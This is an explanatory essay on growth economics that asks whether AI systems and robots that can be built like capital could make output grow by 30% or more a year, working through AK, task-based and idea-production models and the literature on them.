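# AI Labor That Can Be Built Like Capital, and Whether It Would Cause Explosive Economic Growth

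## Why labor limits growth today, and what changes if it can be built

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. In the countries with the highest incomes and the most advanced technology, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Most of the long-range projections that Davidson (2021) reviewed in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* extend roughly that rate to 2100. A smaller body of work examines whether artificial intelligence (AI) could push growth far higher. Firms can turn part of their output into more machines, but not into more workers. The central argument for much faster growth is that if AI systems and robots could do all the work that people do, firms could build workers too. In many standard growth models, output would then double in years or months instead of decades.

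The idea that AI could replace all human labor dates back at least to 1960, when Herbert Simon predicted that it would happen soon (Trammell and Korinek, 2020, first version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*). Simon was wrong about the timing, and economists began to model the possibility in earnest only in recent years. As of July 1, 2026, the twelve indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* showed no decisive evidence of a transformation. Capital's share of income was still rising, but output growth was close to its historical average.

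### Machines, workers and diminishing returns

Four quantities are enough to set out the problem. Output (Y) is everything an economy produces in a year: gross domestic product (GDP) for a country, gross world product for the world. Capital (K) is the stock of things people have made in order to make other things, such as machines, buildings, roads and computers. Labor (L) is the work people do. Technology (A) is the level of know-how, which determines how much a given stock of machines and workers turns out. A production function ties the four together. Weil, in the textbook chapter *Physical Capital*, uses a common one, the Cobb-Douglas form:

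Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

The exponents come from income data. If firms compete and pay for machines and workers according to what each adds to output, the exponent on capital equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. That share averages 0.35 across 53 countries, and Weil rounds it to a third. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts labor's share today at 60%, a little under two-thirds. The exponents are approximate, but modest changes to them don't alter the pattern.

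If technology and the workforce stay fixed, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%. Doubling output takes eight times as many machines, and raising it tenfold takes a thousand times as many. If the first machine yields one unit of output, the second adds 0.26 and the eighth adds 0.09. Davidson illustrates this with a world that keeps producing good laptops and handing them out. People get more done at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use the next laptop.

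The formula may even overstate how much machines can add to output, because it assumes that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another, is exactly one. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) read the evidence as putting today's value at one or below. At one, extra machines always add some output, however little, but below one, the supply of labor sets a limit on output that no quantity of machines can raise.

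Machines also wear out. Depreciation is the share of a capital stock lost each year to wear or obsolescence, and the reinvestment rate is the share of output used to build or replace capital. In Weil's example, an economy has 100 units of capital and 50 units of output per worker. It reinvests 20% of output before depreciation (the gross rate) and loses 5% of its capital a year. It builds 10 units, loses 5 and ends the year with 105, so its reinvestment rate net of depreciation is 10% of output.

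With the one-third exponent, growth in that example slows and eventually stops when capital per worker reaches about 283 units and output about 71, because the economy then builds 14 units of capital a year and loses 14. Doubling gross reinvestment to 40% only raises the stopping point to 800 units of capital and 100 of output. Living standards have kept rising for more than a century because technology has kept improving, mostly in ways that make each hour of labor more productive.

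### Copying the whole economy

A computer maker that wants to double its production could build an equivalent factory across the street and fill it with equivalent workers and materials, as Jones (2019) describes in *Paul Romer*. Economists call this the replication argument, and it also applies to a whole economy. Duplicating every factory, machine and worker should double output.

Economists call this property constant returns to scale, meaning that output doubles when all inputs double. Returns are increasing if output more than doubles and decreasing if it less than doubles. The production function above has constant returns. Doubling capital multiplies output by 1.26, doubling labor by 1.59, and doubling both by 2. The new factory needs no new blueprints, since any number of factories can use the same design.

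Jones offers the argument as a benchmark, and it is hard to dispute when applied to exact copies. The difficulty is getting the inputs. A second factory needs a site, ore and electricity, and nobody can duplicate the earth's land. So far, though, the supply of workers has limited growth more than these other inputs have.

Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because an economy can reinvest output to build more of it, but human labor is not. In developed countries since about 1880, families have had fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output has made people richer and better educated rather than more numerous. Modern economies reinvest little partly because many more factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people consume about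 four-fifths of what they produce, and that most reinvestment only replaces worn-out capital.

Artificial labor would change this. It consists of AI systems and robots that do work people would otherwise do, and that firms can build, own and eventually have to replace, like any other capital. Total labor would then be human labor plus artificial labor, and firms could keep adding to the artificial part. An economy could increase its workers and machines at the same rate, so each new laptop would have an artificial worker to use it.

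Suppose again, using Weil's numbers, that 100 units of capital yield 50 units of output, but that the 100 now include the machine workers. With 20% gross reinvestment and 5% depreciation, capital grows by 5% in the first year. The next year 105 units yield 52.5, and capital again grows by 5%. Growth doesn't slow, because output stays proportional to capital (economists write this as Y = AK). Reinvestment also has a far larger effect on growth than it does when labor is limited. At a gross rate of 70%, the same economy would grow by 30% a year.

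All this assumes full automation, meaning that machines can do every task needed for production, including making more machines, at a competitive cost. One of the main disputes in the field is how much growth would speed up if machines could do most tasks but not all. Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of essential tasks, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". Binder replies that people freed from the automated tasks can move to the ones that remain. If humans still had to handle one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

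The two positions are closer than they seem. A twentyfold increase is more than four doublings, but the supply of people would then limit growth again unless someone had automated the remaining tasks by then. Binder expects that to happen, but this is a prediction about engineering that can't be established by the arithmetic of reallocating workers.

The definition does not require machines to replace people in every service that consumers buy. Binder observes that the machine-making part of the economy can expand just as fast whether or not AI can substitute for doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Trammell and Korinek make a similar point with a model in which machines reproduce without human help but consumer goods still require some human labor. In that model, capital grows rapidly, but how far consumption keeps up depends on how easily machines can replace that labor.

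### Doubling times and the 30% threshold

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity's doubling time is about 0.69 divided by its continuous growth rate, which compounds at every moment instead of once a year. The continuous and annual rates are nearly the same at low growth, but the gap between them widens as growth rises.

| Growth per year | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
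|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 26% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 69% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

World output has recently grown by roughly 3% a year. China averaged 9.5% from 1979 to 2018, helped by adopting technology that richer countries already had. Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by at least 30% a year, about ten times the present pace. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which output must exceed its highest value in any earlier year by more than 30%. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it then recovered to 95, growth that year would be 36%, but the world would still be poorer than before the disaster. The 30% threshold is a convention with no special significance in the theory,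 and even 15% growth would be unprecedented for the world as a whole.

### A higher level, a higher rate, a rising rate

Writers on AI and growth often move between three claims that need different assumptions.

The most modest outcome is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. Partial automation is enough to cause this. In one task-based model that Davidson reviews, automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only temporarily, and growth stays faster only if automation keeps spreading or becomes complete. Similarly, in the model of Korinek and colleagues, a one-time increase in research effort raises the eventual level of the stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate.

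A one-time rise in output can still be fast enough to count as explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu include a burst of rapid automation among their three routes to it. If output rose fivefold in five years, growth would average 38% a year over that period, well above the threshold, even if it later fell back to 3%. A few years of explosive growth would therefore not prove that an economy no longer depended on human workers. A temporary surge may also come before sustained explosive growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes an opening stage in which AI systems direct human labor, before robot factories take over.

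Growth can stay permanently higher only if the economy can build every input that limits it. Full automation would meet that condition, but many models require only that the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers be above one, so that some quantity of machines, perhaps a very large one, can replace any worker. Returns to scale in the buildable inputs must also be at least constant, and gross reinvestment must stay above depreciation. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are perfect substitutes for people, output grows exponentially even if technology stands still. The growth rate is high if machines reproduce quickly and owners reinvest heavily, but it is constant, like the 5% and 30% rates in the example above.

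For the growth rate to keep rising, each round of reproduction must also be faster than the last. Improving technology speeds up reproduction, because a better machine builds more machines in a year. Trammell and Korinek picture robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. Fixed resources weaken the effect. When Trammell and Korinek add land with a 5% share of income, growth eventually stops if technology doesn't improve. If technology improves steadily, growth settles at a constant rate more than ten times higher than before. If machines also do a meaningful part of the research, growth accelerates again.

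Growth can accelerate in two ways. The growth rate can rise without limit while output stays finite at every date, or it can rise so fast that the equations give infinite output on a particular date. Trammell and Korinek dismissed the infinite case in 2020 as physically impossible, and added that ordinary exponential growth cannot last forever either. Claims about any of these three kinds of growth apply only until land, energy or some other limit takes hold, and much of the disagreement is over how long that would take.

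### What the evidence can show

Growth models show what would follow from full automation, but they assume the automation itself. Historical data provide a partial test of the mechanism, since population once rose with output, though figures for the early centuries are shaky. Experiments that put many copies of an AI system on one job bear directly on the replication argument because they show whether the tenth copy adds as much as the first, though only on tasks that researchers know how to score.

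Prices and national accounts are the best sources for estimating how fast automated production could grow. The cost, lifespan and output of a robot or AI worker determine how soon it pays for itself. National accounts cover the whole supply chain because they record what each industry buys from every other. Binder uses the US accounts to calculate how fast an automated industrial sector could copy itself with existing methods. The result is a maximum for those methods, because people will want to consume some of the output. Research on saving helps estimate how much. Simulations also model the transition from an economy with very few robots, but their results depend heavily on the modelers' assumptions.

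Living things and existing machinery give a physical comparison. Bacteria and algae, for example, copy themselves far faster than any economy grows, but they do it without mines, power grids or chip factories, so the comparison is loose. Forecasts and interest rates reflect what experts and investors expect, and both groups may be wrong about something with no close precedent.

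## Growth models with constant returns: machines that make machines

If machines can do every job, the workforce becomes part of the capital stock, and growth depends on how fast that stock can add to itself. In an AK economy, output is Y = AK, where A is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. If s is the gross reinvestment rate and δ is depreciation, the economy builds sAK of new capital each year and loses δK:

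change in K = sAK − δK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, and since output is proportional to capital, output grows at the same rate:

growth = sA − δ

Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. It is also the inverse of the capital-output ratio, which is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output. A ratio of 3 means that A is one-third. With 5% depreciation, the formula gives these continuous growth rates and doubling times:

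| Gross reinvestment rate | Capital-output ratio of 3 | Capital-output ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% (42 years) | 15% (4.6 years) |
| 50% | 11.7% (5.9 years) | 45% (1.5 years) |
| 90% | 25% (2.8 years) | 85% (10 months) |

Full automation does not guarantee fast growth. With a capital-to-output ratio of 3 and 20% of output reinvested, capital grows by 6.7% a year before depreciation of 5%, leaving growth of 1.7%, which is slower than the world economy's current rate. Depreciation stays at 5% however much is reinvested, so raising reinvestment to 50% makes growth seven times faster, at 11.7%. Reinvesting everything would give 28%, the maximum self-reproduction rate at that ratio. These rates are continuously compounded, so the 30% annual threshold for explosive growth corresponds to about 26%. Reaching it would require reinvesting about 94% of output with a ratio of 3, but only 31%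 with a ratio of 1.

At the other extreme, an economy with a ratio of 3 has to reinvest 15% of its output to replace the machines that wear out. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) examine a stricter version of this condition. Early in the transition, some of the saving that pays for automation comes from wages, which automation may reduce. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of capital and artificial labor alone covers the upkeep of both and the cost of further automation. In their model, more artificial labor always increases this saving. Automating another task can strengthen breakaway while lowering output, if it shifts enough income from workers to the owners of machines. Saving from the income of capital and artificial labor could therefore fund further automation well before growth became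 rapid.

### What an AI worker may cost

In 2019 the United States had about $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output, a ratio of 3.5, but people did the work. An automated economy would have to build its workers as well, so its ratio would depend on what they cost. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore model two accumulable stocks:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L is the number of workers, human or artificial, K is all other capital, and A is a fixed level of technology. The economy divides its investment, sY, between AI workers, which cost c dollars each, and other capital.

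Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to workers, the same figure as the exponent on L. For both stocks to grow at the same rate, each worker must then have (0.3/0.7) × c of other capital. Leaving out depreciation, the economy adds 0.7sY/c workers a year. Dividing by L gives the growth rate of the workforce, and substituting for output per worker gives

growth = 0.54 × A × s / c^0.7

The US figures for output, capital and 180 million workers imply that A is about 2,337, so growth is about 1,262 × s / c^0.7. If growth is to be at least 30%, c^0.7 can be at most about 4,200 × s. Raising both sides to the power 10/7 gives the condition

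c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a reinvestment rate of 20%, s^(10/7) is almost exactly 0.1, so an AI worker can cost no more than $15,000. At 50%, the limit is about $56,000. At $15,000 each, the United States could turn a fifth of its 2019 output into 267 million AI workers in one year, more than its human workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the actual cost at about $15,000, based on chip prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power, but they leave out the cost of robot bodies.

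The condition also depends heavily on how much other capital each AI worker needs, so cheap AI workers alone would not be enough. At $15,000 per AI worker, the mix that maximizes growth includes only about $6,400 of buildings, equipment and other capital for each one, compared with nearly $390,000 for an American worker in 2019. The Cobb-Douglas form allows cheap workers to make up for missing equipment, even at ratios far outside the data behind it. If each AI worker needed as much other capital as an American worker has, 20% reinvestment would produce growth below 6% before depreciation, even if the AI workers were free. Machines could do without much of that capital, such as housing, so the actual requirement probably lies between these two cases.

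The calculation also assumes that depreciation is small compared with 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if depreciation were also 30% a year, the reinvestment rate would have to double to 40%. A 30% rate is probably the better assumption for AI workers, since Erdil and Besiroglu's own cost estimate assumes a computer chip lasts three years.

Construction delays matter less, though they aren't trivial. Erdil and Besiroglu also solve an AK model in which investment is a moving average of past saving. By their equations, an average delay of one year would cut growth from 30% to 24%, and two years would cut it to 21%. Delays reduce growth by a larger proportion when growth is faster, so a one-year delay would cut 100% growth to 62%.

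A more basic objection is that the number of people doubles along with everything else in the replication argument, so the argument doesn't show that an economy can keep doubling what it makes for the same number of people without inventing anything new. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this objection, but reply that the richest people in most countries already live far above the average using existing technology, and that raising everyone to their standard would multiply output many times over. That leaves room for a long but limited period of fast growth.

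### Better machines and more computing power

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson found explosive growth in a model with decreasing returns to scale. His production function gives labor an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Machine workers replace people once computers are cheap enough. Hanson assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Before the transition, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards, it grows by 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. If some jobs remain exclusively human, with an exponent of 0.05, doubling takes 27 months.

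Hanson described these parameters as conservative, and the decreasing returns certainly are. The fall in computer prices is a much stronger assumption. Growth after the transition is

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 0.45

where 0.01 is general technological progress, 0.27 is the combined exponent on computers and machine labor, and 0.347 is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. The divisor, 0.23, is the amount by which the exponents fall short of one. If computer prices stopped falling, growth would drop to about 4.3%, the same as before the transition. With prices halving every 2.5 years, which Erdil and Besiroglu give as the recent pace, it would be 37%.

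With constant returns, explosive growth no longer depends on cheaper computers. In a 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. In their simplest case, output is AK + BL, where BL is human workers' contribution. Only AK grows through reinvestment, so labor's share of output falls toward zero and growth approaches sA − δ.

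Steady technological progress would also make the growth rate rise over time, but the rise could be slow. If the capital-output ratio starts at 3, the economy reinvests half its output, and A improves by 1% a year, growth would begin at about 13% and reach 17% after 25 years and 23% after 50. Most of the speedup comes from automation itself rather than from the later acceleration.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) reaches a similar result for almost any production function with constant returns. Restrepo assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that every kind of useful work can be done with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. An economy can't keep growing unless its bottleneck work, such as energy production or logistics, also expands or becomes infinitely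 valuable. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay the same size without holding growth back.

If people alone did some bottleneck task, the value of an extra hour spent on it would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew. Eventually that value would exceed the cost of using computers instead, however much computing the task required. Machines therefore end up doing all bottleneck work, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy that machines use as part of computing power.

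Restrepo takes the growth rate of computing power as given, so the result does not establish how fast it would grow. Recent growth is a poor guide. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. But information-processing equipment still accounts for less than 2% of US GDP, so buyers have been able to expand it by moving money from other uses. Once computers produced most of the economy's output, their number could grow only through reinvestment, and the limit on growth would again be sA − δ, with A rising as chips improved.

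### When some tasks still need people

All these results change if machines can do most tasks but not every one. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model output as a combination of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, so that every task is essential:

Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

X is the amount of each task that the economy performs. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = −1 means an elasticity of one-half. Capital does the automated tasks and people do the rest. If automation stops partway, each extra machine adds less output than the last, and output approaches a ceiling set by the supply of labor. Growth then continues only if technology improves.

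Nearly all tasks can be automated without causing explosive growth. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share approaches 100%, yet growth settles at 2% a year and capital's share of income stays near one-third, because automated goods become so cheap that most spending goes to the few tasks people still do. With ρ = −1, growth of 2% requires machines to take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth of 30% would require about 12%, along with enough investment to supply the machines.

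The ceiling disappears if the elasticity is exactly one. Growth in output per worker then equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of tasks that people still do. If technology improves by 1.3% a year, growth is 2% with a third of tasks automated, 13% with 90% automated and 26% with 95% automated. Incomplete automation therefore speeds up growth permanently at an elasticity of one, whereas a fixed amount of automation produces only a one-time rise in output at any lower value.

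Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the one-time rise could be enormous. They let f be the share of tasks that machines can't do cheaply and suppose that machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else. All the economy's other inputs then move to the remaining tasks, each of which receives 1/f times as much as before, and output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, output increases 100-fold. At ρ = −1, total output is the harmonic mean of the tasks, which is one divided by the average of 1/X. Before automation, X is 1 for every task, so output is 1. Afterwards, X is infinite for the automated tasks, so they add nothing to the average. The remaining tenth of tasks each have an X of 10, and together they contribute 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so output is 1/0.01 = 100.

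| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400-fold | 89-fold | 20-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 32-fold | 10-fold |
| 25% | 16-fold | 8-fold | 4-fold |

The formula gives the same labor ceiling that Aghion and colleagues describe, so both papers imply that essential tasks would eventually stop growth. This paper puts more emphasis on growth before the ceiling, which could be a hundred times today's output. An economy that rose toward it quickly would grow explosively on the way.

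Erdil and Besiroglu admit three weaknesses in this argument. Machines would not supply unlimited input. If they raised the input to each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, even a 50-fold rise in output would require machines to do 81 times as much work as the human workforce. Most of the 100-fold gain therefore depends on a very long expansion of the machine stock.

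They also have no good evidence for the value of f, and they see no obvious reason for it to be below 25%. Finally, the rise could be slow. A 100-fold increase averages at least 30% a year only if it takes about 18 years or less. Over 50 years it would average just under 10% a year, and over a century 4.7%. Limited automation may raise growth far less. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use US data to calibrate how much essential tasks would slow the process.

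Consumption growth also depends on which tasks remain human. Suppose that, in Trammell and Korinek's model of self-reproducing machines, consumer goods are made from capital and human labor with a Cobb-Douglas production function. If capital's exponent is one-third, consumption grows a third as fast as capital, so 30% growth in machines would bring 10% growth in consumption. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor were below one, human labor would limit consumption however fast the machines multiplied.

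Some tasks can remain human without slowing growth at all, at least for a while. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, measure capital so that one unit does as much of an automated task as one person would. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do. When K/L is above Φ/(1 − Φ), machines are plentiful in their tasks and people are scarce in theirs. At or below that ratio, there are more people than the remaining human tasks can usefully employ. Some of them work alongside machines, an extra machine is worth exactly as much as an extra person, and output is

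Y = A(K + L)

The economy then behaves like an AK economy even though people still do some tasks. If machines can do 90% of tasks, the threshold is nine machine workers per person, and output at that point is ten times what people could produce alone. If machines can do 95%, the threshold is 19 and output is 20 times as high, the same figure as in Binder's argument about moving workers to the remaining tasks.

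This phase ends unless automation continues, because reinvestment keeps raising K/L, and labor becomes scarce again once K/L passes the threshold. But Aghion and colleagues note that if automation spreads fast enough relative to investment, their model becomes an AK model. Without other technological progress, long-run growth is therefore limited by whichever is slower, the spread of automation to new tasks or the reproduction of capital.

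### Why measured substitution does not settle the question

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the United States that range from 0.45 to 0.87. Perfect substitution, as in an AK economy, means an infinite elasticity. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) puts this case outside the empirically relevant range because it requires an elasticity far above existing estimates.

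Those estimates describe how firms combine workers with the machines they can buy now, none of which can do everything a worker does. The elasticity could change abruptly if one that could became worth buying. Trammell and Korinek show how this could happen in a model where robots that can do all human work are available from the start but are too expensive at first. Capital and labor combine in the usual Cobb-Douglas form, with an elasticity of one, until capital per worker passes a threshold. Firms then start building robots, and the two inputs become perfect substitutes at the margin. Economists couldn't predict this change from the elasticity measured just before the threshold, which would still be one.

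With capital's exponent at one-third, firms start building robots when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. US capital per worker was nearly $390,000 in 2019, so a robot that could do all of a worker's job would already be worth building if it cost less than about $780,000. This limit is generous because the model ignores the possibility that robots wear out faster than other capital. Still, it suggests that the elasticity has stayed low because no such machine has been available at a realistic price. In this model, rising wages would eventually make even a very expensive robot worthwhile.

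The threshold in Korinek and Suh's model doesn't depend on the elasticity between tasks either. Even when tasks are very poor substitutes for one another, a person and a machine are interchangeable within any task that both can do. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI systems that learn each task from data that economic activity produces. In its model, capital and labor can be complements at any given moment, but as data accumulate, machines take over more tasks, and the economy eventually behaves as if the two were substitutes. Once capital can also accumulate, growth becomes explosive even if tasks are strong complements.

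All three models assume that machines can eventually do each task at some finite cost, which is the point in dispute. They show that a low elasticity today is compatible with full automation later, but they aren't evidence that it will happen. Low estimates are still evidence about timing, because they reflect how much work machines haven't been able to take over so far. The 100-fold calculation may also be too optimistic. If some estimates include firms' decisions to automate more tasks when wages rise, the tasks themselves are harder to substitute than those estimates suggest.

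The last tasks could take especially long to automate. When Farboodi and colleagues hold the capital stock fixed, the share of tasks left to people falls only as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, going from 10% to 1% would take nine times as long as it took to reach 10%. People would keep those tasks because employing them would still be cheaper than using machines at the going price of computing.

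## Growth models with increasing returns: more workers and more ideas

The constant-returns models let the number of machines grow, but they either hold technology fixed or assume it improves at a given rate. If machines also do research, their number affects that rate, and growth can keep accelerating.

Unlike a machine, an idea can be used in any number of places at once. In Davidson's example, one factory's use of a new solar panel design doesn't stop another from using it. Economists call ideas non-rival because of this property, and Paul Romer built a theory of growth on it in 1990.

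The replication argument already relies on many factories being able to use the same designs, so that twice as many factories and workers can make twice as much. If better designs also double what each factory makes, output rises fourfold. Labor, capital and technology together therefore have increasing returns to scale, although labor and capital alone have constant returns. Growth depends on how much technology improves when an economy puts more into research.

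### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the growth of technology to research effort and to the level of technology already reached. Erdil and Besiroglu use this form:

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ / A^φ

A is the level of technology and I is research effort, meaning the people, AI systems and equipment that an economy devotes to research. The duplication exponent, λ, determines how much discovery speeds up when research effort rises. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate of technology if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is one-half. λ can be below 1 because, for instance, several teams make the same discovery.

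The other exponent, φ, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If φ is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of research produces. Steady progress then requires ever more research, which is roughly what has happened in rich countries.

For technology's growth rate to stay constant, I^λ has to rise as fast as A^φ. Each 1% increase in research effort can therefore eventually raise technology by λ/φ percent. This ratio also equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort when both rates are steady, so economists can estimate it from past data without knowing either exponent.

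In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues estimated a ratio of about 0.32 for US total factor productivity, the usual statistical measure of A, meaning that research effort grew about three times as fast as technology. At that ratio, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by 25%, and doubling technology takes nearly nine times the effort.

### The condition for accelerating growth

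Now suppose that capital does all the work, in laboratories as well as in factories:

Y = A × K^β

The exponent β gives the returns to scale in capital alone. It is 1 if copying all the capital doubles output, and less than 1 if production also needs something that nobody can copy, such as land.

Trammell and Korinek give a short derivation of the condition for growth to accelerate. If the capital stock stays proportional to output, Y can replace K in the production function, and output is proportional to A^(1/(1 − β)). Better technology raises output directly and also pays for more capital. If research effort is a fixed share of output, the idea production function becomes

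growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1 − β) − φ)

Growth accelerates if the exponent on A is positive, because each improvement then makes the next one come faster. That requires λ/(1 − β) to exceed φ, or, rearranged,

λ/φ + β > 1

The derivation assumes that β is below 1. When β equals 1, any positive value of λ/φ is enough.

With Bloom and colleagues' estimate, β must exceed 0.68 for growth to speed up. At exactly 0.68, doubling capital multiplies output by 1.60, and doubling research effort eventually multiplies it by 1.25. Together they double output, so growth stays steady. If land takes 5% of income and capital earns the rest, β is 0.95. Even the exponents in Hanson's model, which has decreasing returns, add up to 0.77 and would exceed the threshold. Today's economy falls short because capital's exponent is only about a third, which adds up to 0.65 with the 0.32 for research, and the sum must exceed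 1.

This result would hold even if the true ratio were half the estimated 0.32, because β would then need to exceed 0.84, which is still less than 0.95. A more serious uncertainty is whether capital could do all the work, since the value of β depends on it.

### How doubling times shorten

If technology keeps up with research effort, output is proportional to K^(λ/φ + β). With β at 1 and λ/φ at 0.32, doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 2.5. A fixed reinvestment rate adds new capital 2.5 times as fast to a stock twice as large, so capital's growth rate rises by 25% and the next doubling takes 20% less time.

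The table shows this process for three values of the sum, starting with a doubling that takes five years. It leaves out depreciation and sets λ at 1. Smaller values of λ and φ in the same ratio would give slower acceleration.

| λ/φ + β | Second doubling of capital | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Equations reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5 years | 5 years | 50 years | Never |
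| 1.05 | 4.8 years | 3.7 years | 43 years | After 147 years |
| 1.32 | 4.0 years | 8 months | 22 years | After 25 years |

The last column contains infinities because the doubling times keep shrinking and have a finite sum. In the bottom row, 5 + 4 + 3.2 and so on adds up to about 25 years, so the equations imply infinitely many doublings within that time. Economists call this hyperbolic growth.

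The economist Robert Solow objected that saying a quantity will eventually exceed any bound is very different from saying it will do so "before Christmas". Davidson agrees that a finite world can't produce infinite output, but replies that many scientific theories hold only within certain ranges. The equations could describe growth for a long time before physical limits made them stop applying, but the date when they reach infinite output is not a forecast.

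Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, for example, that built-up land could expand by roughly a factor of 100. In the bottom row, capital would reach 100 times its starting value after about 19 years, with the last doubling taking 17 months. If some limit stopped growth at that point, most of the acceleration would already have happened.

Passing the threshold does not guarantee fast growth, however. With a sum of 1.05, growth accelerates, but over the first ten doublings it is only slightly faster than the steady growth in the top row. The initial speed depends on reinvestment and the cost of machines, as with constant returns.

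### Davidson's argument

Davidson's 2021 case for explosive growth combines this condition with an account of economic history. It runs as follows:

1. Ideas are non-rival, so labor, capital and technology together have increasing returns to scale.
2. If extra output leads to more of all three, growth accelerates, unless ideas get harder to find very steeply.
3. Until about 1880, extra output did lead to more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up over the long run.
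4. After that, extra output no longer led to more people. Capital and technology alone do not have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating.
5. AI systems that could replace people in both production and research would make labor accumulable again.
6. Growth would then accelerate as it did before, and could pass 30% a year before some other limit stopped it.

Besides the historical steps, Davidson uses models that economists built to explain growth since 1900. These models also produce explosive growth if capital can replace labor effectively enough.

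Those models matter because steady growth is hard to explain. In many theories it occurs only if a parameter has one exact value, just as growth in the table is steady only when the sum is exactly 1. Semi-endogenous growth models avoid part of this problem. In these models φ is positive, and technology has grown steadily because the number of researchers has grown steadily. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth. If it does, growth should slow this century as population growth slows, unless something else takes over researchers' work.

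Davidson thinks the replacement step would cause explosive growth only with much faster automation of a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the adoption of new technology.

### Copying machines and improving them

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, which lets machines copy themselves, is a more dependable way to get much faster growth than automating research, which lets them improve themselves. Automated research would speed up the shift to faster growth, but might not cause it if people still had to do the production.

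In that case output is roughly proportional to A × L, where L is the number of workers. The economy buys its research machines out of output, so research effort is also proportional to A × L, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − φ) × L^λ

With a constant population, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than φ, which would require a ratio of λ to φ more than three times Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32. At their estimate, a 1% improvement in technology lets the economy build 1% more research machines, which can support only another 0.32% improvement, so each round is smaller than the last.

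If the population grows, automating research raises long-run growth only slightly. Using a ratio of one-third, Trammell and Korinek calculate that technology would grow half as fast as the population instead of a third as fast. With 1% population growth, that is 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

The short run could be very different. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, they estimate, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Chip production could grow a great deal before a shortage of people to build chips limited it. At a ratio of 0.32, ten times as much research effort would eventually double the level of technology, and a thousand times as much would raise it about ninefold. This one-time gain could bring explosive growth if it came quickly enough.

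Automated researchers could also work out how to automate production. Davidson finds this the most convincing reason to expect explosive growth from automated research, and Trammell and Korinek also think it could make a temporary acceleration permanent. The argument is plausible, but automated research is then a way of reaching full automation, so the outcome depends on how hard the remaining production tasks are to automate.

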